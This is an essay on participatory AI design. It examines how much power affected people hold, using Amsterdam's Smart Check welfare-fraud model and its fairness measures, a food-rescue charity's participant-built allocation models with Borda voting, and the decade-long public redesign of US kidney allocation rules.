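
Critics have long distinguished being heard from being able to decide. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described an eight-rung ladder of participation in American cities, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, officials inform and consult people but keep the power to decide. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler scale with four modes. The table applies these modes to the choice of a bank's lending rule.

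| Mode | What borrowers do |
|---|---|
| Consult | Rank three thresholds that the bank has prepared |
| Include | Discuss the arguments for and against those thresholds |
| Collaborate | Draft possible rules with the bank's staff, who choose between them |
| Own | Decide how to make the rule, what it should be and whether to use a model |

The mode of participation can change during a project. Borrowers might help define the problem and then have no say over the model or its later updates. Costanza-Chock therefore suggests plotting the degree of participation at each phase, and notes that communities rarely control a design from start to finish.

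Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers about AI projects that their authors described as participatory. All the projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its inputs, objective or decision threshold, and eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Only three projects involved community members throughout.

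No project let participants rule out AI, but a project that abandoned AI at its participants' request might never have appeared in a paper about AI design. Such omissions are less likely to explain the other figures. A borrower who can redesign the refusal letter but not change the approval threshold has no say in the decision itself.

A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks much more encouraging, but it shows only that communities can lead AI projects, not that they usually do. Mushkani catalogued 131 initiatives and classed 39 as led by communities and only six as public consultations. People helped formulate the problem in 85 of the initiatives but helped develop the model in only nine. These proportions may not be typical, because Mushkani left out projects in which participants could not influence decisions and drew partly on a set of 95 that Magana Arango and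 Shilton had chosen as varied examples.

Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, used the ten principles to assess 26 papers on participatory AI and justice published between 2019 and 2025. In ten of the papers, participants and researchers mainly exchanged information to guide the design, while five attempted or advocated an equal partnership. These numbers are not success rates, because several of the 26 papers were theoretical and involved no participants.

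Participants in the papers seldom came from community-run organisations. One exception was a coalition of San Diego residents who demanded a role in overseeing the city's "smart" streetlights. Because the residents had organised themselves, they could contest or refuse the technology instead of only commenting on it.

### Free labour and borrowed approval

Many advocates of participation worry that it can make matters worse. Mona Sloane and colleagues, whose work Lupetti and colleagues discuss, point out that AI already relies on the participation of people who label data and test models, usually without any say in what a company builds. They contrast this labour with long-term partnerships that aim at justice. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can use participants' contributions to improve products and raise profits. Bondre adds that some organisations present badly paid data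 labelling and content moderation as community engagement.

An institution can also use participation as a cover for decisions it has already made. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), participation that begins after an organisation has fixed its goals and data has little power to change fundamental choices. The organisation can adopt the suggestions it likes and keep control of the agenda. It can also disregard participants' views altogether, as Amsterdam did when it tested a welfare model that the citizens it consulted had rejected.

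Critics of justification worried that it could serve as a cover story, and a claim about participation can do the same. A bank that says "borrowers helped to design this policy" suggests that they could have changed it. If they could not, the bank is giving a refused applicant a false reason to accept her refusal, even if the workshops took place and the participants enjoyed them.

Costanza-Chock agrees with much of this criticism, and design justice is partly a response to it. Ownership would let communities share in the profits and credit, and governing councils would give them a continuing say. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in a system, which would make empty claims easier to expose. The ledger should also list the requests the institution refused and why. Otherwise a bank could log fifty changes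 to its letters without mentioning that borrowers had asked for a different threshold.

Participants also need some power after a system's launch, since later updates can undo what they agreed on. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a system for reporting crises by voice that its author is helping to develop in Malawi. Community councils are meant to oversee the system's data, updates and decisions about where to use it. The article presents this as an early experiment, so it is too soon to say whether the councils will be able to stop an update they oppose.

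### Who speaks for a community

Members of a community do not all hold the same views. Birhane and colleagues observe that an invitation to participate never reaches everyone, and the people it misses often have the least time, money or education. Those who attend may not feel equally free to speak. In workplace projects, managers and unions have often undervalued the work women do, which can limit women's influence on the design.

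Costanza-Chock proposes working with organisations that marginalised people lead and can hold to account. This is better than letting a company pick a few agreeable individuals. But people who belong to no organisation still go unheard, and an organisation can have its own dominant group. As intersectionality suggests, Black women may be as easy to overlook in a women's group or a Black community group as they were at General Motors.

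A representative does not have to share every characteristic of the people she speaks for. In another case that Crenshaw discusses, a court awarded damages to Black women but refused to extend them to all Black workers because it decided that the women could not represent Black men. Crenshaw objected to this reasoning. But people do need a way to correct or replace whoever represents them. Institutions should also report disagreements within a community, since a unanimous summary may reflect only the views of whoever wrote it.

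### Time, money and expertise

Even willing participants have limited time. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. There can also be legal obstacles. A researcher on a welfare project noted that the children it affected could not make decisions about it.

Participation requires less than the first objection implies. Borrowers can contribute most to a few decisions, such as what the system is for, which facts it should count and which mistakes are worst. They do not need to make technical choices, such as which programming language to use. The typographers in UTOPIA could judge a prototype by trying to lay out a page, so they did not have to become programmers. Children and others who cannot take part directly need representatives, which brings back the problem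 of holding those representatives to account.

Money is a more serious obstacle. In Malawi, the cost of travel, translation and paying participants exceeds a typical budget for developing AI. The practitioner who worried about people's free time admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this better than nothing. Two hours may be better than nothing if the designers find and correct a mistake as a result, but they are worse than nothing if the institution uses them to claim the community's approval. An agency that cannot afford more should say that it consulted a few people briefly, and justify the system on other grounds.

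### Leadership that others can accept

Designers who give one group the lead also need to justify that choice to everyone else. Costanza-Chock discusses a project on gentrification, where rising rents force residents out. A typical participatory project would bring together residents, newcomers, landlords, developers and officials. A design justice project might hear from all of them during its research, but organisations representing the residents who suffer most would then lead the work. A newcomer who also cannot find a home could reasonably ask why those organisations should lead.

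One answer is that somebody always leads a design. At present it is usually professional designers and the institutions that pay them, and they rarely have to justify their leadership to tenants or travellers. The people who suffer most from a design also have the most to lose if the next one fails. Costanza-Chock adds that designs based on design justice principles can work better for everyone. For example, a ramp helps both wheelchair users and parents with pushchairs. Nobody has much reason to object when a design benefits everyone in this way.

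Where interests conflict, no design will work better for everyone. Suppose transgender travellers led a redesign of airport screening and decided to abolish groin searches. Other passengers would share any increase in the risk of an attack, so they would be owed reasons for the decision. Binns's requirement that decisions rest on grounds people could not reasonably reject applies to decisions made by a community as much as to those made by a government.

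The people most harmed therefore have the strongest case for leading when the task is to define the problem, propose alternatives and demand answers to their objections, and a weaker case when it is to decide what risks strangers must bear. For example, transgender travellers could lead the design of a less intrusive search, while a public body answerable to all passengers decided how much extra risk was acceptable. That body would owe the travellers a justification if it rejected their design, and the other passengers one if it adopted it.

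## Amsterdam's welfare check, an explainable model that the consulted citizens rejected

In March 2022 a council representing welfare claimants advised the city of Amsterdam to stop developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city had chosen a type of model that people can read, and its staff had shown the council how the model worked. The city removed some of the inputs the council objected to and continued development, so it owed the claimants a justification for rejecting the rest of the advice. The alderman in charge ended the project after a pilot in 2023 went badly.

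*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that public employment and welfare agencies have actually used. Smart Check is an exception because the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data.

### Investigating fewer people

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

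The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money (Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025)). The city projected in one document that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year. Preventing debt is a better reason to investigate people than catching fraudsters, but they would find the home visit just as unpleasant.

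### A score that people can add up

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Such a model learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value of that input raises or lowers the score, and adds up the contributions. It builds the curves in many small steps, each correcting some of the error left by earlier steps.

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

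A hypothetical version with three inputs might score an applicant like this:

−0.2 (starting value) + 0.5 (earlier benefits) − 0.1 (few assets) + 0.3 (several addresses) = 0.5

Such models usually add up log-odds. Her total of 0.5 converts to a risk score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation, so it would send hers. Without the 0.3 for her addresses, her score would be 0.55, below the threshold. Knowing this, she could check whether the city had recorded her addresses correctly.

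The sum resembles the SHAP attribution for the refused loan, but SHAP works out each feature's share afterwards, for a model that may have calculated its output quite differently. An explainable boosting machine calculates its output by adding up the contributions, so they describe the calculation faithfully.

The curves do not show whether the model learned from good examples. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and admitted that staff had labelled these cases partly by subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been harsher on one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

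That difference can make the scores far too high. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7 in 100 ordinary applications are. If the model is otherwise accurate, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about a 9 per cent chance that an ordinary application with that score is worth investigating.

### The Participation Council's advice

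The Participation Council (Participatieraad) advised the city on work and income. It had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021 the Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, data and parameters, the bias analysis so far and the effect on staff's work. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled that the members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

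In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three concerns. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as a person's year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

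In its letter, the council said that around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score about 97 honest applicants to find three dishonest ones. Officials could reply that a caseworker already read all 100 applications, and that the model also looked for innocent mistakes that might lead to debt. Both points are fair, but whether the gain justified the intrusion depended on how well the model worked, which nobody yet knew.

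The complaint about transparency seems harsh after such a detailed presentation, but the one about democratic control was justified, because the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

The team removed age and other potentially discriminatory inputs and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion" and its members feared another scandal. That fear was also a reason to oppose the project, given what had happened to the parents on childcare benefits.

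### Four ways to measure unfair mistakes

In May 2022, two months after the council's advice, the team ran the model on recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The team needed a measure of fairness to test for bias, but the available measures gave conflicting results, as the figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show.

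| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

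Out of 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 35 (14 wrongly and 21 rightly). Out of 100 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 53 (18 wrongly and 35 rightly). Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be flagged by mistake, but the flags they received were also more likely to be correct.

The measures conflict because staff considered a larger share of applications from non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. The published rates imply about 60 in 100, compared with about 47 in 100 for Dutch applicants. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some flags counted as right were wrong, and the one measure on which Dutch applicants did worse would be the least trustworthy.

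The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The choice was reasonable for a city worried about harming innocent people, but it would not have treated innocent people equally, because 53 per cent of Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70 out of 100 applicants in both groups, an innocent applicant's chance of being investigated (the false positive rate) would have been 34 per cent in the non-Dutch group and 26 per cent in the Dutch group.

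Several gaps between the groups can shrink together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Flagging 34.58 per cent of both groups, and 13.70 per cent wrongly, would equalise every measure in the table except the false positive rate. But the city would then have to overlook about 14 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants whom the model had rightly flagged. As long as the groups differ in this way and the model makes mistakes, it cannot satisfy all four measures. The city had to decide which inequality it could defend, and being able to read the model's curves did not help it decide.

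### A correction that did not last

By the city's measure, the original model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team tried to correct the model's nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some cases count more than others. Among the cases worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between facts common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation.

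When the team tested the new version, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. Internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, as had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city later said it had not checked whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. If the team corrected that too, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and bias would be harder to detect in each smaller group.

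The city was more confident. Its Algorithm Register entry for the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

The pilot ran during the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model made only the first selection. One employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

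This time the bias went the other way. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find something than those started by caseworkers. A threshold set too low for ordinary applicants could explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. But a low threshold would not explain the reversed bias, and raising it might not have corrected that bias.

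### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot because he could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others on the project would have preferred about another year of testing.

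A council committee discussed the final evaluation in February 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April, the city council agreed with the alderman. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member for the Greens, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

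### Two accounts of the same pilot

The city's project page gives a more favourable account of the pilot than Lighthouse Reports does.

| | Lighthouse Reports | openresearch.amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | More investigations, with little change in how often they found something | Appeared to perform better than the old method |
| Wrong flags | Too many people wrongly flagged | Fewer false positives |
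| Bias | Against women and Dutch applicants | Inconclusive |

Part of the disagreement may come from what each source counts as a false positive. It could be any application that the model wrongly flagged, or only one that also got past the first employee and led to a needless full investigation. The first number could rise while the second fell. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports says that the model completely replaced the old selection during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with, while the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications.

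Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is better supported, because it published its data and code, while the project page gives no figures. Lighthouse acknowledges that its analysis is limited because the city ran the tests itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

On bias, both accounts could be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is 22 per cent more women than men, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. With more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be much stronger evidence. An inconclusive result was still a good reason to stop, because the city had made non-discrimination a condition and could not show that the model met it.

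### What the council needed to know

To object to the use of age, the Participation Council had to know that the model used it, but not how much each year of age added to the score. A list of inputs was enough, and the city could provide one for any model, however opaque. The council's objection about proportionality required knowing even less about how the model worked. It needed to know what the model was for, whose data it used, how rare fraud was and what an investigation was like. Some members knew more than the data scientists about what an investigation was like.

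The council also asked the kind of question that a court would. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that under Dutch law a rule that disadvantages a protected group can be justified only if it serves a legitimate aim by suitable means, its benefit is proportionate to the harm, and no less intrusive means are available. Weerts concludes that fairness measures can never replace this assessment. In Amsterdam, a smaller gap between two groups would not have shown that scoring every applicant was necessary.

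Inspecting the model did not reveal the bias either. As with airport scanners, someone had to count the results. Lighthouse Reports had the model and its documentation but could not tell which applicants it wrongly flagged, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing their records. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind.

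An explainable model could have helped staff dismiss a flag based on an outdated address, and helped the applicant contest it. But these benefits would have come after the city had decided to score applicants, a decision the council opposed.

### The caseworkers were biased too

The officials had a serious argument for continuing. While testing the model, the city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few institutions do this before introducing an algorithm. Ending Smart Check meant returning to the caseworkers' existing process, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described as "a bit like no decision".

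In October 2023, the city's executive argued in a letter to the local audit office that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It also agreed with the auditors that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. Smart Check supports the second point, since the city discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model.

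The first point is weaker here. The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, the corrected one looked better in tests, and the pilot was inconclusive. The caseworkers' bias is a good reason to change how they work, but it justifies a model only if the model does better. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated ("we have always said that"), and she could consistently oppose both that system and the model.

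In a 2024 draft letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink proposed that the city learn more about the caseworkers by adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Investigators who look only at people under suspicion never learn how many errors they would find among the rest. Random checks would show this, and could also provide better training data than the past investigations did. But they would also subject people to an investigation without any reason to suspect them.

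### Asked, but unable to refuse

According to the project page, citizen participation played a "crucial role", and the city council's concerns matched those of the Participation Council. Participation changed the model, but the project continued for 20 months after the advice and ended only when the pilot produced results that the alderman could not defend. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, report a similar pattern in the city's AI policy, where participation often came late and served to consult people or legitimise plans.

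After the consultation, the city could truthfully tell an applicant that the model ignored her age because people in her position had objected to the use of age. But those people had also advised against the project, so the city could not honestly say they had accepted the model. If it mentioned the consultation at all, it should have told her about that advice and explained why it went ahead.

The city's best reason for going ahead was that only a test could show whether the model was worth having. But the 2022 test had no consequences for applicants, and the city could have tested the corrected model on new applications in the same way. It might then have found the reversed bias without exposing anyone to an unnecessary investigation.

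Giving the Participation Council a veto would also have been a problem, because fifteen people cannot decide for about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might have preferred a model to a suspicious caseworker, or for the other residents who pay for the benefits. The elected city council had the authority to refuse on everyone's behalf. But officials did not tell it about Smart Check until a year after the Participation Council gave its advice, and it voted only after the alderman had stopped the pilot. As a result, nobody who represented the applicants could refuse the model before it began selecting them for investigation.

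The claimants also had little say over which problem the city should solve. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more concerned about the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in their circumstances and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system might need much of the same personal data, so the council's privacy objection would remain, but the people it selected could gain money. In a survey of 331 residents, Fontes and Jansen found that respondents were more willing to share data for a public benefit but considered income data largely off-limits. The respondents did not fully represent the city's population.

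Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in 2024 and now has an advisory council for welfare instead. The new council has at most 12 seats, and clients or their representatives must hold at least six of them (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025). Former members of the Participation Council cannot join (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), which brings in new people but excludes those who had spent months examining Smart Check.

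## Donated food and donor kidneys, two allocation rules shaped by the people they affect

Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop some inputs from Smart Check, but had no say in how the model weighed one applicant against another. In two American cases, people with a stake in a rule helped set its priorities. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, let donors, recipients, volunteers and staff build models of their own views, and a vote among the models was then used to choose where surplus food should go. The national transplant network publicly debated for ten years who should get a donated kidney. There isn't enough donated food or enough kidneys for everyone, so any rule leaves some people without, and they have the strongest claim to a justification.

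### From paired choices to a model

412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. A dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

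The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving time. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations.

The models could use eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area a recipient serves and the weeks since its last donation. The researchers took these from an earlier study of what people at the charity considered fair (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*), keeping the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. People had also mentioned how quickly an organisation can hand out food, but it is not one of the eight.

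Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions that described two imaginary recipients and asked which should get a donation. The software scored each recipient by multiplying every factor by a weight and adding the results. It then adjusted the weights until the scores fitted the participant's choices as well as possible, allowing for some inconsistency. If someone regularly chose a poorer area over a shorter drive, poverty ended up with a large weight. In a later session, participants could write their own rule by giving points to each factor.

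Fifteen people completed all the individual sessions. They compared their two models without knowing which was which, and ten preferred the one the software had learned. Fourteen of them also answered 50 new questions. The learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of their answers, and the written rules 78 per cent. Many had trained the learned model last, so it had the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking.

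The director of a shelter and food pantry chose the rule he had written over the model learned from his answers, although the rule predicted only 76 per cent of those answers and the model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. A staff member chose the learned model. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but her answers about particular pairs gave more weight to travel time, and she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. How researchers ask people about their priorities can therefore change which priorities enter the rule.

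### Three votes on a load of bread

Suppose a bakery offers a load of bread and three organisations could take it.

| Recipient | Drive | Local poverty rate | Weeks since last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 10 minutes | 20% | 6 |
| Pantry | 25 minutes | 50% | 2 |
| After-school club | 20 minutes | 25% | 4 |

A dispatcher's model gives 5 points for each week since the last donation and deducts 1 for each minute of driving. A volunteer's model gives 1 point for each percentage point of poverty and also deducts 1 for each minute of driving. The third model, from someone who works for a different pantry, counts only poverty.

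Borda count, a voting method, combines the models' rankings by awarding points for each place. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| Model | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Score 20, 2 points | Score −15, 0 points | Score 0, 1 point |
| Volunteer | Score 10, 1 point | Score 25, 2 points | Score 5, 0 points |
| Pantry worker | Score 20, 0 points | Score 50, 2 points | Score 25, 1 point |
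| Total | 3 points | 4 points | 2 points |

The pantry gets the bread. Only the order of the scores counts, so nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers.

But every participant except one thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. With these weights, and no donor voting, the shelter gets 2 × 46 + 1 × 19 = 111 points, the pantry 2 × 19 + 2 × 24 = 86 and the club 46 + 24 = 70. The shelter now gets the bread, although two of the three voters put the pantry first.

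Participants gave staff more weight than donors because staff see the whole operation, while donors have no further part in it once the food leaves their premises. Even the donors gave their own group little weight. Seeing the whole operation is a good reason to trust staff on whether a delivery is practical, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much poverty should matter. Because only three staff members took part, each of their models had about 15 votes in 100, compared with three for each recipient organisation's model.

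Participants had less influence over the voting method. The researchers proposed the Borda count, and people generally liked it, but three had difficulty thinking of an alternative. One said he was fine with it because he didn't know how else to do it, which is weak evidence that he would have chosen it.

Recipient organisations also had a stake in the outcome. Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to benefit from a dishonest model, because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. This seems too confident, since a large pantry whose model always favoured large organisations would help itself fairly often. With three votes in 100, however, it would not gain much.

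### Fairer deliveries, on paper

The researchers ran the combined models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated between March and August 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
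| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that a more equal distribution would mean longer drives, but in the simulation the median drive was shorter. Poorer areas also did better, as most participants had wanted.

Participation was not the only reason the food was spread more evenly. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so almost any method that did not rely on dispatchers' memories would have spread the food more evenly. Random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, and the fact that the rule did so reflects the participants' priorities. But the study did not test a rule written by staff or researchers alone, which might have done just as well.

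The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not take the type of food on offer, but it did not account for organisations that turn down a delivery for other reasons or volunteers who decide not to drive. The software was also designed to show a dispatcher the top 12 recipients and let her choose. Participants liked this because a dispatcher may know things that are not in the models, such as who makes peach pies. But if dispatchers keep picking familiar names from the 12, much of the improvement could disappear. When the study was published, the researchers had not yet used the system for real deliveries.

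All the participants said the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, in some cases because they had found the choices hard to make themselves. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly". However, the participants were speaking to the researchers who had built the system, and there was no comparison group. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust those researchers, a reason that would not apply to a pantry that had never met them.

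The most useful change of opinion was a drop in one volunteer's trust in the charity. When the researchers showed participants the average model for each group, she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she now had an accurate view of the charity's priorities and could challenge them. Staff also learned from the models that they disagreed with each other about whether larger organisations should come first, and that volunteers cared less about short drives than staff had assumed.

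### Ten years of argument about kidneys

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, used to rank candidates largely by how long they had waited. A kidney that could have worked for decades might go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient might receive one that soon failed and then rejoin the list.

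David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the rule was replaced. According to Stanford HAI's summary, patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked together on the new rule from 2004 to 2014. A committee of the network published its ideas, held public meetings, asked for comments and revised its plans. It considered three main approaches.

| Approach | Who would come first | Main objection |
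|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant (LYFT) | Candidates whose lives a transplant would lengthen most | Older patients would lose many of their chances |
| Age matching | For most kidneys, candidates within 15 years of the donor's age | It might break the law against age discrimination |
| The rule adopted | For the best fifth of kidneys, the fifth of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant; for other kidneys, mainly those who have waited long or are hard to match | Older patients would still rarely get the best kidneys |

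LYFT ranked patients roughly by how many years of life a transplant would add. If a 30-year-old could expect to live 25 years with a transplant and 12 without one, her gain was 13 years. If a 65-year-old could expect ten years with a transplant and five without, his gain was five, so she would rank above him even if he had waited much longer. Supporters could argue that this ranking would produce more years of life from the same number of kidneys. But that argument treats a year of life as equally valuable whoever receives it, and the 65-year-old can reasonably object that he has as much claim to his remaining years as the 30-year-old has to hers.

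Clive Grawe, a middle-aged patient with an inherited kidney disease, raised this kind of objection at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007. At another forum in January 2009, the committee presented a version that combined LYFT with other factors, and then it dropped LYFT. Critics objected to the effect on older people, and they also thought the formula was too complicated and its predictions about individuals too uncertain.

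The compromise rule took effect in December 2014. It estimates how long a candidate will live after a transplant from only four facts: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list years later. This helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

### Forecasts as an aid to judgement

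The committee could predict many of a proposal's effects before adopting it, because a separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, ran simulations. These applied the proposed rule to past kidneys and candidates, estimated which offers hospitals would accept and predicted how long the recipients would live. By August 2009 the committee was reviewing runs 34 to 40. It then asked for a run that combined age matching with reserving the best fifth of kidneys for the candidates likely to live longest. The registry's report (Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues (2010), *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting*) was to show the results by age, ethnicity, blood group and diagnosis.

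Suppose a simulation of 1,000 transplants predicted an average gain of eight years for recipients under 50 and four years for everyone else.

| Rule | Kidneys for people under 50 | Kidneys for people aged 50 or over | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait first | 450 | 550 | 5,800 |
| Most life-years first | 650 | 350 | 6,600 |
| Compromise | 490 | 510 | 5,960 |

A 60-year-old can see that the life-years rule would give her age group 200 fewer kidneys and add 800 years of life overall. She can argue that this asks too much of older patients, and a 30-year-old can disagree. Neither needs to know the formula or how the software predicts survival. Explaining one candidate's score would help them much less, because it would not show who gains and who loses when the rule changes.

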